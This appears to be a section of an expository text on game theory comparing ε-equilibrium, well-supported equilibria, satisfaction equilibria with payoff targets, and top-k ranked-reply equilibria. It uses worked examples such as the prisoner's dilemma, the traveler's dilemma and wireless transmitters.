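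A relative tolerance does not depend on the units of payoff. It requires each player to get at least 1 − ε times the best available payoff, as in "within 3 percent". Payoffs must be nonnegative, and zero must be meaningful. If we add 1 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator gets 3 out of a possible 4 against another cooperator, a shortfall of 25 percent, and 0 out of a possible 1 against a defector, a shortfall of 100 percent. The additive regret is 1 in both cases. If we add another 99, the relative shortfall is about 1 percent in both. A percentage is a sensible tolerance for a firm's profits, which have a natural zero, but the zero is arbitrary for payoffs that only rank outcomes and gambles.

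### Well-supported equilibria

A player's average shortfall can be small even when one of their actions falls far short of the best reply. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate with probability 0.01 and otherwise defect. Cooperating earns a player 1 less than defecting, so each player's regret is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. The profile is therefore a 0.01-equilibrium, even though the shortfall from cooperating is a hundred times the tolerance. Ghosh and Halpern (2017), in *Games With Tolerant Players*, use a mixture of this kind to show how permissive the definition is.

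A well-supported ε-equilibrium excludes this by requiring every action that a player uses with positive probability to be within ε of the best reply. The mixture above is well-supported only if ε is at least 1. Levine points out that a player with a given average loss may be earning slightly less than possible all the time, or a lot less occasionally. In a large population, the second case can also mean that a few people behave very differently from the rest. Ghosh and Halpern build on that reading by giving each person their own tolerance. One cooperator in a hundred then makes sense if at least one person in a hundred would accept a loss of 1, even if nobody else would accept any loss.

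Every well-supported ε-equilibrium is also a plain one, because an average of shortfalls that are each at most ε is at most ε. A plain equilibrium can be converted into a well-supported one, but the plain one must have a much smaller tolerance. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and n players, *Playing Anonymous Games using Simple Strategies* (2016) shows how to turn any plain equilibrium with tolerance ε²/(4n) into a well-supported ε-equilibrium. For two players the starting tolerance is ε²/8, so getting a well-supported equilibrium at 0.1 this way requires a plain one at 0.00125. *Computing Nash Equilibria* gives a similar result for two players with m actions each, but its starting tolerance is ε²/(8m), which shrinks as the number of actions grows.

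The method is to delete bad actions, as *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) does in a related setting. Suppose two players are at a plain equilibrium with tolerance 0.00125. The method deletes every action that falls short of the best reply by more than 0.05, which is 40 times the tolerance, and moves its probability to the same player's remaining actions. Each player moves a total probability of at most 1/40, because otherwise their average shortfall would have exceeded 0.00125. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so this changes the payoff of each of the opponent's actions by at most 1/40, or 0.025, and the gap between any two of them by at most 0.05. An action that was within 0.05 of the best is therefore still within 0.1.

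Applying the deletion to the prisoner's dilemma mixture removes cooperation, so both players always defect. The resulting well-supported profile is close to the original but may lack the behaviour that made the original interesting.

### Where a tolerance might come from

Dixon reads ε as the cost of deciding on a new price and putting it into effect. If changing costs $30, a firm with a regret of $28 does best to keep its current price, so its behaviour is fully rational once we count that cost. This explains why players remain at a profile. It does not apply to a player who has no current strategy and so can choose the best one at no extra cost. Ghosh and Halpern mention a case that extends the explanation to such a player, in which somebody has recommended a strategy and departing from it takes some trouble.

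A cost of changing price also implies more than a tolerance does. A firm that must pay to change its price will leave it alone when the gain is smaller than the cost, whereas a firm that tolerates a $30 loss might change its price every week, as long as each new price earned within $30 of the best. Dixon chose ε-equilibrium over an explicit model of the costs because it is more general, but it doesn't predict that firms will leave their prices alone.

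The effort of thinking is a weaker justification for the tolerance. To know that her regret is at most ε, a player must know roughly what the best reply would earn, which is the calculation she was supposed to avoid. She may be within ε of the best payoff without knowing it, but then ε describes how well she does, and we need another explanation of how she got there, such as trial and error.

Another possible reason to accept a near-best reply is that people do not notice, or do not care about, very small differences. Ghosh and Halpern suggest that a player may be indifferent between payoffs of a and a − t when t is small enough. The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce formalized such preferences in 1956 and called them semiorders. In the simplest version, a person prefers x to y only if x is worth more than y by at least some threshold. Luce's example was a row of 401 cups of coffee, each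 with a little more sugar than the one before. A drinker cannot tell neighbouring cups apart, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Being indifferent between each cup and the next therefore does not imply being indifferent between the first and the last, although the standard theory assumes it does.

If every player has preferences of this kind, a profile from which nobody prefers to move is an ε-equilibrium, with ε equal to the threshold. The problem with the row of cups does not arise here, because regret compares a player's strategy with the best one rather than with its neighbour, so small losses cannot add up. But the argument supports only tolerances that are too small to notice, and anyone would notice the difference between 2 and 3 in the prisoner's dilemma if the payoffs were in thousands of dollars. The argument also fits the well-supported form better than the plain one,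 since somebody who cooperates one time in a hundred is choosing something noticeably worse on that occasion.

### Payoffs that are slightly wrong

The tolerance may also reflect the analyst's error. The payoffs in a model are estimates, so players who choose perfectly by their true payoffs can look slightly careless when we judge them by the estimates. Levine treats ε as a measure of how far the true payoffs may differ from the ones in the model.

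Let uᵢ be player i's payoff in the game as written and vᵢ the true payoff, and suppose the two differ by at most δ in every outcome. Expected payoffs are averages over outcomes, so they also differ by at most δ. Now take any Nash equilibrium s of the true game and any other strategy t for player i. Then

uᵢ(t, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s) ≤ [vᵢ(t, s₋ᵢ) + δ] − [vᵢ(s) − δ] ≤ 2δ.

The first step applies the error bound to each payoff. The second step holds because switching from s to t does not raise the player's payoff in the true game. Every equilibrium of the true game is therefore a 2δ-equilibrium of the game as written.

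The exact equilibria of the written game may not include those of the true game. Mailath and colleagues give an example with one player and two actions. The model assigns a payoff of 0 to Left and 1 to Right, but the true payoffs are 1 for Left and 0 for Right. An analyst who looks only for exact equilibria will predict Right, but the player will choose Left. If the analyst knows that each payoff may be off by up to 1, and therefore allows a regret of up to 2, the prediction will include both actions.

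The converse also holds for pure profiles, as Mailath and colleagues show. Let s be a pure profile in which no player's regret exceeds 2δ. If we raise each player's payoff at s by δ, and lower by δ what each player would get by deviating alone, every gain from deviating falls by 2δ. No player then gains by deviating, so s is an exact equilibrium of a game whose payoffs differ from the original ones by at most δ. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation has a regret of 1. If the true payoff for mutual cooperation were 2.5 instead of 2, and that for defecting on a cooperator 2.5 instead of 3, cooperating would be an exact best reply to cooperation.

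The backward argument does not hold in general for mixed profiles. Cooperating with probability 0.01 gives a regret of only 0.01, but cooperation is worth 1 less than defection whatever the other player does. Payoff errors of 0.005 would have to be a hundred times larger to close that gap.

It does hold for well-supported mixed profiles. Suppose every action a player uses has a payoff within 2δ of the best payoff, M. The payoffs of those actions then lie between M − 2δ and M, so we can bring each of them to M − δ by adding or subtracting at most δ, changing the player's payoff from that action by the same amount whatever the others do. We subtract δ from the payoff of each unused action, which leaves it at M − δ or below. All the actions in use are now exact best replies, and the same adjustment for every other player makes the profile a Nash equilibrium of the adjusted game.

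The forward argument also produces well-supported profiles. Every action that players use in an equilibrium of the true game is an exact best reply there, so in the written game it falls short of the best reply by at most 2δ. A profile is thus a Nash equilibrium of some game within δ of the written one exactly when it is a well-supported 2δ-equilibrium of the written game. This is the most precise justification for a tolerance, and it favours the stricter, well-supported form. Players can still choose exact best replies to their true payoffs, and the right ε depends on how well the analyst knows those payoffs.

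### Does ε-equilibrium permit too much?

A list that is sure to include the true equilibrium may be very long. Levine agrees that this is the real weakness of ε-equilibrium, which he thinks makes too many predictions rather than false ones. His example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of $10 and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Levine and Drew Fudenberg calculated that players in experiments lost an average of $0.99 each by not making best replies. A tolerance of $0.99 allows an ε-equilibrium in which half the offers are $5.00, and another in which every offer is five cents.

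He replies that a theory that is sometimes weak and sometimes strong is still useful if we can tell which it is in a given case. We can work out the set of ε-equilibria before anybody plays. In some games, such as the voting and competitive bidding games he discusses, the set is narrow and the prediction is informative. In the ultimatum game the set is wide, and he thinks psychology might help narrow it.

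In Dixon's model of price-setting firms, when ε is small and the industry is large, all prices are close to the competitive price in every ε-equilibrium where all firms sell something, under either way of rationing customers. In the traveler's dilemma, a one-cent increase in tolerance can weaken the prediction abruptly. With a tolerance of $3.99, the only pure ε-equilibrium is (180, 180), but with a tolerance of $4, all 121 pairs of equal claims qualify.

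An analyst who expects travelers to ignore a gain of about $4 therefore knows beforehand that the model can hardly predict what they will ask for. But the analyst must have a figure for ε before seeing the claims, because anyone who chooses ε afterwards can make it large enough to fit whatever the travelers did. The figure can come from the cost of reprinting a price list or from a known margin of error in the payoffs, but not from a general sense that people are not perfectly careful.

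## Satisficing players in games: payoff targets and ranked replies

The condition for an ε-equilibrium has the same form as Nash's condition, and so do the conditions for payoff targets and ranked replies. Write Fᵢ(s₋ᵢ) for player i's acceptable-reply set against the others' play, s₋ᵢ. A profile s is stable if

sᵢ ∈ Fᵢ(s₋ᵢ)

for every player i, meaning that every player's strategy is in that player's set. The notions differ only in what the set contains.

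| Notion | Replies in player i's set |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | those with the highest payoff against s₋ᵢ |
| ε-equilibrium | those within ε of the highest payoff |
| Payoff target | those with a payoff of at least Γᵢ, a constant |
| Top-k equilibrium | those with fewer than k strictly better replies |

In the traveler's dilemma from the first section, suppose the other traveler names 300. Naming 299 then earns $304, 298 earns $303, 297 earns $302, 296 earns $301, and both 295 and 300 earn $300, so 299 is the only best reply. A player who tolerates earning $1 less than the best payoff also accepts 298. One who accepts the three highest-paying replies accepts 299, 298 and 297, and one with a payoff target of $300 accepts anything from 295 to 300.

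Now suppose the other traveler names 181. Naming 180 earns $185, naming 181 earns $181, and every higher claim earns $176. A tolerance of $1 admits only the best reply, 180. No reply reaches $300, so the set for that target is empty. The top three replies include every possible claim because all claims above 181 tie for third.

Under each of these notions, a player who accepts a reply also accepts every better one. The acceptable replies are therefore the top part of the player's ranking, and the notions differ in where they place the cutoff.

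Perlaza, Tembine and colleagues (2011), in *Quality-Of-Service Provisioning in Decentralized Networks*, used this form to model radio devices that need a certain transmission rate and gain nothing from a higher one. They noted that it gives Nash equilibrium when each player's set of acceptable replies contains exactly the best replies. The form works with any rule that sorts replies into acceptable and unacceptable, so it does not require payoffs. *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* (2014) similarly replaces each player's payoff function with a rule for selecting moves. Its equilibria are the Nash equilibria when the rule is to maximise.

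### Satisfaction equilibrium

Ross and Chaib-draa introduced the version with payoff targets in *Satisfaction Equilibrium* (2006), for players who know little about the game. Most equilibrium concepts assume that players know or can observe each other's actions and payoffs, but a player can check whether her own payoff has reached a target without knowing anything about the others. A satisfaction equilibrium is a profile in which all players' payoffs reach their targets. Perlaza and colleagues later extended the term to any rule for acceptable replies.

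With payoff targets, the condition sᵢ ∈ Fᵢ(s₋ᵢ) becomes

uᵢ(s) ≥ Γᵢ

for every player i. Unlike the conditions for Nash equilibrium and ε-equilibrium, this one does not compare a player's payoff with what she could get by switching. To find the satisfaction equilibria of a payoff table, we only have to look for the cells in which everybody gets enough.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets −1. If both players have a target of 1, mutual cooperation is the only satisfaction equilibrium, because in every other outcome at least one player gets 0 or less. If both targets are 0, mutual defection is also a satisfaction equilibrium. If both targets are 2.5, there is no satisfaction equilibrium, because a player can reach 2.5 only by defecting against a cooperator, who then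 gets −1.

Under Simon's cautious rule from 1955, Row rejected both actions at a target of 1 because she did not know what Column would do. Here she judges her reply against what Column actually does, so cooperating is good enough if Column cooperates, no matter how much more she could get by defecting. In Nash's version of the game, where mutual cooperation pays 1 and a lone defector gets 10, targets of 1 again leave only mutual cooperation, although each player could get 9 more by defecting alone.

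This stability is fragile. Defecting against a cooperator yields 3, which also reaches a target of 1, so both actions are in the player's set. If one player switched to defecting, she would still reach her target, but the other's payoff would fall to −1 and no reply would raise it to 1. Perlaza and colleagues refine the notion by assigning each action a level of effort and requiring every player to reach the target with the least effort. If cooperating takes even slightly more effort than defecting, mutual cooperation no longer meets this requirement and, with targets of 1, neither does any other profile.

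### Players who cannot be satisfied

A player who misses her target may have no reply that would reach it. *Generalized satisfaction equilibrium*, a weaker notion, allows for such players. *Generalized Satisfaction Equilibrium for Service-Level Provisioning in Wireless Networks* defines it as a profile in which no unsatisfied player could become satisfied by changing strategy alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two notions lead to very different results when the targets are high.

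| Target for both players | Satisfaction equilibria | Generalized satisfaction equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | mutual cooperation, mutual defection | the same two |
| 1 | mutual cooperation | all four profiles |
| 2.5 | none | all except mutual cooperation |

With targets of 1, no reply to a defector is satisfactory, so a player facing one cannot reach the target by switching. With targets of 2.5, mutual cooperation is the only profile that fails the weaker notion, because each player could reach 3 by defecting. Yet it is the only profile that satisfies the stricter notion when targets are 1.

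Suppose each payoff is replaced with 1 if it reaches the player's target and 0 if it does not, as Simon did with the house price. The pure Nash equilibria of this two-valued game are exactly the pure generalized satisfaction equilibria, as *Bayesian Rationality in Satisfaction Games* (White, Rynkiewicz and colleagues, 2023) recounts. Every satisfaction equilibrium is among them, since nobody can improve on a payoff of 1, but Perlaza and colleagues show that there can be others. In their example, the payoffs are (0, 0) and (1, 1) in the first row and (1, 0) and (0, 0) in the second. The cell with (1, 0) is a Nash equilibrium because the row player already gets 1 and the column player would get 0 either way, even though both players could be satisfied at (1, 1).

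The results in these examples depend mostly on the choice of target, and Stirling, Goodrich and Packard (2002), in *Satisficing Equilibria*, object to targets for that reason. If a target is too low, players give up payoff needlessly, and if it is too high, no option meets it. Stirling et al. add that in a game, what satisfies one player may depend on what satisfies another, and that it is hard to set a good attainable target without first finding the best outcomes, which satisficing was supposed to make unnecessary. Their own "satisficing equilibrium" instead requires that an option's benefits at least equal its costs and that no other option give more benefit without costing more, or cost less without giving less benefit.

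### When everybody can reach the target

Radio transmitters illustrate how targets can conflict. Fasoulakis, Tsiropoulou and Papavassiliou (2018), in *A New Theoretical Evaluation Framework for Satisfaction Equilibria in Wireless Networks*, study transmitters that share a frequency, so that each one's signal is interference for the others. Suppose there are two, with powers p₁ and p₂, that half of each one's power reaches the other's receiver as interference, and that background noise is 1. The first transmitter's rate is

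½ log₂(1 + p₁ / (½p₂ + 1)),

and it reaches a target of Γ when

p₁ ≥ (4^Γ − 1)(½p₂ + 1).

With a target of ½, the factor 4^Γ − 1 is 1, so each transmitter needs at least half the other's power plus 1. Both meet this condition at a power of 2. With a target of 1, the factor is 3, and each transmitter needs at least one and a half times the other's power plus 3. No pair of powers meets both conditions, because each transmitter would need more power than the other. Fasoulakis and colleagues prove that, if the transmitters have enough power, two targets are compatible exactly when the product of the two interference factors is below 1/((4^Γ₁ − 1)(4^Γ₂ − 1)). Here the product is ¼, which is below the bound of 1 for targets of ½ but above the bound of 1/9 for targets of 1.

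This example also shows why engineers like targets. A transmitter that maximizes its rate always gains by using more power, so at the Nash equilibrium both transmitters use the maximum. If the maximum is 10, each gets a rate of about 0.71 but uses five times the power that was enough for a rate of ½. The advantage of targets depends on the device having no use for the extra rate.

Perlaza and colleagues give a general condition under which a finite game has a satisfaction equilibrium. Every player must always have an acceptable reply, and the profiles must be ordered so that higher profiles lead to higher acceptable replies. The Knaster–Tarski theorem, a fixed-point theorem for ordered sets, then yields an equilibrium. Taken literally, the condition leaves each player only one acceptable reply to any given play, but the argument also works if we pick one reply from each set of acceptable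 replies, such as the lowest power that reaches the target. With targets of ½, that power rises with the other transmitter's power and never exceeds the maximum of 10, so an equilibrium exists.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the prisoner's dilemma with targets of 1, a player facing a defector has no acceptable reply, yet mutual cooperation is still a satisfaction equilibrium. Under the generalized notion, finding a pure equilibrium is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

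### Mixed strategies and a second meaning of ε

There are several ways to apply a target to a player who randomises. Perlaza and colleagues require that the player's action be acceptable with probability 1. Every combination of actions that could occur in equilibrium must then satisfy every player, which makes it a pure satisfaction equilibrium. A game therefore has a mixed satisfaction equilibrium only if it has a pure one, and randomising cannot solve the existence problem the way it does for Nash equilibrium.

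They also define an "epsilon-satisfaction equilibrium", in which each player's action is acceptable with probability at least 1 − ε. Here ε limits the probability that a player is dissatisfied, whereas in an ε-equilibrium it limits how much payoff a player could gain by changing strategy. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma have a target of 1 and cooperate with probability 0.9. Each is satisfied whenever the other cooperates, so this is an epsilon-satisfaction equilibrium for ε = 0.1. But each player's regret is 0.9, so it is an ε-equilibrium only if ε is at least 0.9. Under mutual defection, both players have zero regret but are certain to be dissatisfied.

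An epsilon-satisfaction equilibrium with some ε below 1 exists whenever each player is satisfied in at least one profile, even if those profiles differ. If all players give every action a positive probability, each of them is sometimes satisfied. However, ε may have to be large. With targets of 2.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, a player is satisfied only when she defects and the other cooperates. The smaller of the two players' chances of being satisfied is highest when both choose each action with probability 1/2. Each is then satisfied a quarter of the time, so the smallest possible ε is 0.75.

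Alternatively, a player may be satisfied if her average payoff reaches the target. If Row cooperates with probability p and Column with probability q, Row's average payoff is 3q − p and Column's is 3p − q. If both choose by tossing a fair coin, each averages 1 and so meets a target of 1, although each gets less than 1 half the time. When targets are lower limits on average payoffs, a mixed generalized satisfaction equilibrium always exists in a finite game. Simon's 1953 draft includes both this condition and the one on probabilities.

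White and colleagues propose a further relaxation in which a coordinator draws a profile at random and privately recommends to each player their part of it. In equilibrium, no player can raise their probability of being satisfied by disobeying. This is the game theorist Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, applied to the two-valued game.

### Ranked replies

Pradelski and Tarbush use rank instead of targets or distances. The rank of a reply is 1 plus the number of replies that the player strictly prefers to it, given what the others do. Each player i has a number kᵢ and accepts any reply of rank kᵢ or better. They call a profile a satisficing equilibrium if every player's reply is acceptable. "Top-k equilibrium" is a better name because it is harder to confuse with "satisfaction equilibrium", which refers to payoff targets.

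In a (2,2) equilibrium, each of two players uses a best or second-best reply, while a (1,1) equilibrium is a pure Nash equilibrium. Raising any player's k keeps all the existing equilibria and may add more. Rock-paper-scissors, for example, has no pure Nash equilibrium, because at least one player always wants to switch. In a draw, both players are using their second-best reply, since only a win would be better. When one player wins, the loser is using the worst reply, so the three draws are the only (2,2) equilibria.

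An action's rank depends only on which of any two outcomes a player prefers. Changing the payoffs without changing their order therefore doesn't affect the equilibria, which avoids the previous section's problems with units and scales. Adding an action such as burning down one's own house, which shrank a cooperator's rescaled regret, doesn't change the rank of any better action. But an ordering of outcomes is not enough to compare mixed strategies, because their average payoffs depend on the size of the gaps between payoffs. Pradelski and Tarbush therefore study only pure actions and leave a mixed version to future research.

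A person might use a lower-ranked reply because she has not examined every option. If she examines eight of ten options and takes the best of those, at most two unseen options can be better. Her choice is therefore among her top three, even if she doesn't know its rank and believes it is the best. Other people may knowingly pass over the best option. The economist Amartya Sen suggested that somebody might take the second best to avoid appearing greedy. The number k covers all these reasons, and we cannot tell from choices alone which one applies.

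### Which games have a top-k equilibrium

Pradelski and Tarbush prove that top-k equilibria exist in nearly all games with many players, even if k is very small. To make "nearly all" precise, they fix the number of players and actions and treat every possible ordering of the outcomes as equally likely.

In a random game with n players and m actions each, a player's action in a given profile is their best reply with probability 1/m, so the profile is a pure Nash equilibrium with probability 1/mⁿ. There are mⁿ profiles, so the game has one pure Nash equilibrium on average. The number approximately follows a Poisson distribution, because there are many profiles and each is unlikely to be an equilibrium, nearly independently of the others. The probability of having none is therefore about 1/e, which leaves the 63 percent of games from the first section that have a pure Nash equilibrium.

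Suppose any one player may use a second-best reply while everyone else uses a best reply. For each player, there is on average one profile in which that player alone uses a second-best reply, so the average number of acceptable profiles rises from 1 to n + 1. The probability of getting none falls to about e^−(n+1), which for ten players is roughly 1 in 60,000. The theorem does not cover the case where we choose in advance which player settles for second best. The average number of acceptable profiles is then only 2, and about 86 percent of games have at least one.

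The proof must account for profiles not being quite independent. If two profiles differ only in one player's action, that player cannot be using a best reply in both. But each profile has few such neighbours, only 90 out of ten billion profiles when ten players have ten actions each. The Chen–Stein method from probability theory bounds the error from ignoring these links. For six players with ten actions each, the bound in the proof already implies that at least 98 percent of games have an equilibrium in which at most one player uses a second-best reply.

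Some games have no equilibrium even when k is much larger. Suppose two players have ten actions each, and colour the 100 cells of the payoff table like a chessboard. Let the black cells in each column be Row's five worst replies to that action of Column's, and let the white cells in each row be Column's five worst replies to that action of Row's. In every cell, one of the players is using one of their five worst replies, so the game has no (5,5) equilibrium. For other numbers of players and actions, Pradelski and Tarbush construct such games with Hall's theorem, a result about when the members of one set can be matched with members of another.

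However, every game of this size has a (6,6) equilibrium. Against each of Column's ten actions, Row has four replies that rank below sixth, which rules out 40 cells. The same count for Column rules out at most another 40. At least 20 of the 100 cells are left, and in those each player uses one of their six best replies.

The guarantee weakens as the number of players grows. If there are at least as many players as actions per player, there is a game in which, at every profile, at least one player is using their worst reply. Large games almost always have an equilibrium in which one player uses a second-best reply and the others use best replies, but a few have no equilibrium for any k smaller than the number of actions per player.

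A theorem about most orderings may not hold for a particular market, because the games that economists study are not random draws. Rock-paper-scissors and some models of price competition, for example, lack a pure Nash equilibrium because of their structure. Pradelski and Tarbush therefore also identify a class of games in which a top-k equilibrium must exist. It extends the class of potential games, in which a single ranking of all the profiles agrees with every player's ranking of their own possible changes of action. A profile at the top of that ranking is a Nash equilibrium, because no player can improve on it alone.

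In the extended class, a player's ranking may differ from the common one, as long as each reply's rank for that player is less than its common rank plus k. At the top of the common ranking, every player's reply has a common rank of 1, so its rank for the player is at most k. For example, if firms choose among production processes and each prefers those whose inputs are in less demand from the others, the game is a potential game. If each firm also likes to share a process with one particular competitor when demand for the inputs is otherwise equal, there may be no pure Nash equilibrium, but there is an equilibrium in which every firm uses one of its two best replies.

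### How much top-k equilibrium rules out

An equilibrium concept that accepts nearly every profile would have an equilibrium in nearly every game but predict almost nothing. To check for this, Pradelski and Tarbush calculate the share of profiles that top-k equilibrium excludes. In the most permissive version that still excludes something, players may use any reply but their worst. With n players and ten actions each, this version accepts a random profile with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 81 percent for two players, about 12 percent for 20 and about half a percent for 50. When there are many players relative to the number of actions, even this version excludes nearly every profile in most games.

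It excludes much less in the least favourable games, where the players' worst replies all fall in the same profiles. Each player has one worst reply to any given play by the others, so with ten actions each, it excludes only a tenth of the profiles.

The share of excluded profiles can also make a prediction look sharper than it is. The average number of top-k equilibria in a random game is the product of the players' k's. If 20 players have ten actions each and every player accepts either of their two best replies, the average is about a million. That is a tiny share of the game's 10²⁰ profiles, but it still leaves a million possible outcomes, compared with one pure Nash equilibrium on average. Pradelski and Tarbush acknowledge that their notion needs a theory of which equilibrium players will select.

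### The traveler's dilemma under each notion

The traveler's dilemma, which Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994, shows the selection problem in a small game. Pradelski and Tarbush use a version with claims from $2 to $11 and a bonus or penalty of $2. Its only pure Nash equilibrium is for both travelers to claim $2. If both claim $11, each gets $11. A traveler who switched to $10 would get $12, and one who switched to $9 would get $11, so $11 ties for second place. The same holds for lower matching claims, except that $3 is the only second-best reply to itself and $2 is a best reply to itself. All ten matching pairs are therefore (2,2) equilibria, and so are $2 against $3 and $2 against $4. The high claims people tend to make in experiments are consistent with these equilibria, but so are low claims.

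In the version from the first section, with claims from $180 to $300 and a $5 penalty, all 121 matching pairs are equilibria only when both players accept their five best replies. Against a claim of 300, claims of 299, 298, 297 and 296 all earn more than 300 does, so 300 is the fifth-best reply. The (2,2) equilibria are (180, 180), (181, 181), and 180 paired with 181 or 182.

The result also depends on how finely the travelers can divide a dollar. If they may name cents, every claim from $295.01 to $299.99 does better against $300 than $300 does, so the rank of $300 falls from 5th to 500th, while the regret rises only from $4 to $4.99. Rank is very sensitive to the number of options close to the best one but unaffected by the units of payoff, whereas regret depends on the units and changes little when such options are added. This difference matters in the 11–20 game, which a later section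 works through, because ε-equilibrium and top-k equilibrium make opposite predictions there.

Payoff targets can select high claims without a separate theory of selection. If each traveler wants at least $300, only (300, 300) satisfies both, since unequal claims leave the higher claimant with less than $295. If each wants at least $250, the satisfaction equilibria are the matching claims of at least $250 and the unequal pairs whose lower claim is at least $255. But the high prediction comes from the high target, and the theory does not explain why the travelers should want $300.

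Payoff targets act more like tolerances when a player has several of them. Rajasekaran et al. (2023), in *Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Satisficing Goals*, study players who want to pass as many payoff thresholds as they can, and prove a one-way connection with ε-equilibrium. Suppose each traveler has a threshold at every multiple of $5. At (300, 300), undercutting raises a traveler's payoff from $300 to $304, which passes no new threshold, so both stay. In general, if no player can reach another threshold, nobody can gain $5 or more, so the profile is an ε-equilibrium with a tolerance of $5. The converse fails because at (299, 299) the regret is also $4, but undercutting raises a traveler's payoff from $299 to $303, past the threshold at $300. With these thresholds, the only equilibria are the 25 matching pairs at multiples of $5.

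### Which notion is closest to Simon's?

A payoff target is the closest of these standards to Simon's 1955 model, because it is the same as his aspiration level. Satisfaction equilibrium leaves out his account of how people search and adjust their targets. Two players with targets of 2.5 in the prisoner's dilemma would presumably lower them, and if both targets fell to 2, mutual cooperation would satisfy both players. Satisfaction equilibrium takes the targets as fixed, so it has no solution when both are 2.5.

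ε-equilibrium is further away, because its standard moves with the best available payoff. Ranked replies are harder to place. Pradelski and Tarbush cite a later description by Simon, from 1997, of a decision maker who picks an option that "meets or exceeds specified criteria". Being among the k best is a criterion in this broad sense. But it is a relative one, and Barberà (2015), in *Ordinal Relative Satisficing Behavior*, describes choosing one of the r best options as a relative version of satisficing. A house seller who accepts any of her three best offers would take $5,000 if only two buyers offered more, and refuse $19,000 if three did. Simon's seller with a level of $15,000 would do the opposite in both cases.

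Examining eight of ten options and taking the best is closer to satisficing as "best so far", a definition attributed to Simon in his later years. Like Simon's seller, the person who does this stops before seeing every option, but she stops after a fixed number, however good or bad they are, whereas the seller keeps looking until an offer reaches her price.

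## Nash equilibrium as the case of zero tolerance

Nash equilibrium is the strictest case of both ε-equilibrium and top-k equilibrium. Setting ε = 0 gives Nash's condition, and setting k = 1 for every player gives the pure Nash equilibria. Fixed payoff targets have no setting that corresponds to Nash equilibrium. A small positive ε gives nearly the same answer as Nash equilibrium in some respects and a very different one in others.

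### Shrinking the tolerance

A profile in which no regret exceeds 0.01 is also one in which no regret exceeds 0.02. Lowering ε can therefore remove ε-equilibria but never add any. The Nash equilibria remain at every ε, and they are the only profiles that do, because a regret smaller than every positive number must be zero. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates with probability p has a regret of p, so the ε-equilibria are the profiles in which neither player cooperates with probability above ε. Every profile qualifies at ε = 1, and the set shrinks to mutual defection as ε falls to 0.

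In a finite game, the limit of a sequence of ε-equilibria is a Nash equilibrium if ε goes to 0 along the sequence. Suppose the profiles s¹, s², … have tolerances ε₁, ε₂, … that go to 0, and suppose the profiles converge to s. A player's expected payoff is a sum of payoffs multiplied by probabilities, so a small change in the probabilities changes it only slightly. The same goes for the best-reply payoff, which is the largest of finitely many such sums, and so for regret, which is the difference between the two. Hence

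regretᵢ(s) = lim regretᵢ(sⁿ) ≤ lim εₙ = 0

for every player i, and s is a Nash equilibrium.

In a finite game, every sequence of strategy profiles has a convergent subsequence, because the probabilities all lie between 0 and 1. We can use this to prove a stronger result. For any finite game and any distance δ > 0, there is a positive ε such that every ε-equilibrium lies within δ of a Nash equilibrium. If no such ε existed, we could pick a sequence of ε-equilibria, with ε shrinking to zero, that were all at least δ away from every Nash equilibrium. A subsequence would converge to a profile that was also at least δ away. But we have just seen that such a limit is a Nash equilibrium, which is a contradiction. The proof does not establish how small ε has to be.

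Top-k equilibria are nested in the same way, as Pradelski and Tarbush note, but k takes only whole numbers, so there is no limit to take as k approaches 1.

### The gap for pure profiles

In a finite game where players use only pure strategies, a small enough tolerance leaves exactly the Nash equilibria. The game has finitely many pure profiles, and at each one that is not a Nash equilibrium, the largest regret of any player is positive. Let g be the smallest of these largest regrets. If ε is below g, every pure ε-equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

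In the prisoner's dilemma g is 1, and in the traveler's dilemma, with whole-dollar claims from 180 to 300, it is $4.

A tolerance above zero can change which replies players accept without changing the equilibria. With a tolerance between $1 and $4, travelers accept some replies that are not best, but (180, 180) is still the only pure equilibrium.

Mailath and colleagues apply the gap argument to finite games that last several rounds. They require each player to be within ε of the best payoff after every possible history of play, and show that when ε is small enough, the only pure-strategy profiles that meet this requirement are exact equilibria. How small ε must be depends on the game, including its length, which matters for the long repeated games in a later section.

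The argument fails when there are infinitely many pure profiles. In the joint project from the first section, a partner whose effort differs from the best reply by d loses d² dollars. An error of 0.1 costs one cent and an error of 0.01 costs a hundredth of a cent, so every positive tolerance also admits profiles other than the equilibrium.

With mixed strategies too, even a very small tolerance can allow play that is not a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player can always cooperate with some probability below ε. Requiring well-supported equilibria rules this out for any tolerance below 1, because cooperating always falls short by 1 and so cannot be used at all. The requirement does not help in matching pennies. If both players show heads with probability 0.51, one side of the coin wins with probability 0.51 and the other with probability 0.49, so both are acceptable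 at a tolerance of 0.02. The same happens at any smaller positive tolerance if the probabilities are closer to 1/2.

### One cent of regret, $499 of difference

A textbook example shows how far an ε-equilibrium can be from every Nash equilibrium. Its payoffs are in dollars, and the tolerance is two cents.

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays U** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays D** | 1.01, 1 | 500, 500 |

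At (U, L), Row could gain one cent by switching to D, and Column would lose a dollar by switching to R. Their regrets are one cent and zero, so (U, L) is an ε-equilibrium. But D pays Row more than U whatever Column does, so Row must play D in any Nash equilibrium. Column's best reply to D is R, which pays $500 instead of $1. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore (D, R), where each player gets $499 more than at (U, L).

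The same construction works for any positive ε. Replacing 1.01 with 1 + ε/2 makes Row's regret at (U, L) equal to ε/2. The 500 could be any larger number.

The example works because regret measures what a player gains by switching while the other player stays put. Row gains only a cent from D as long as Column keeps playing L. But once Row plays D, Column can gain $499 by switching to R, and Row then gets $500 as well. (U, L) is therefore an unlikely outcome if the players think ahead. Column can see that D is always better for Row, and so should expect D and play R. If Row expects R, she has a strong reason to play D, even if she would not have switched for a cent.

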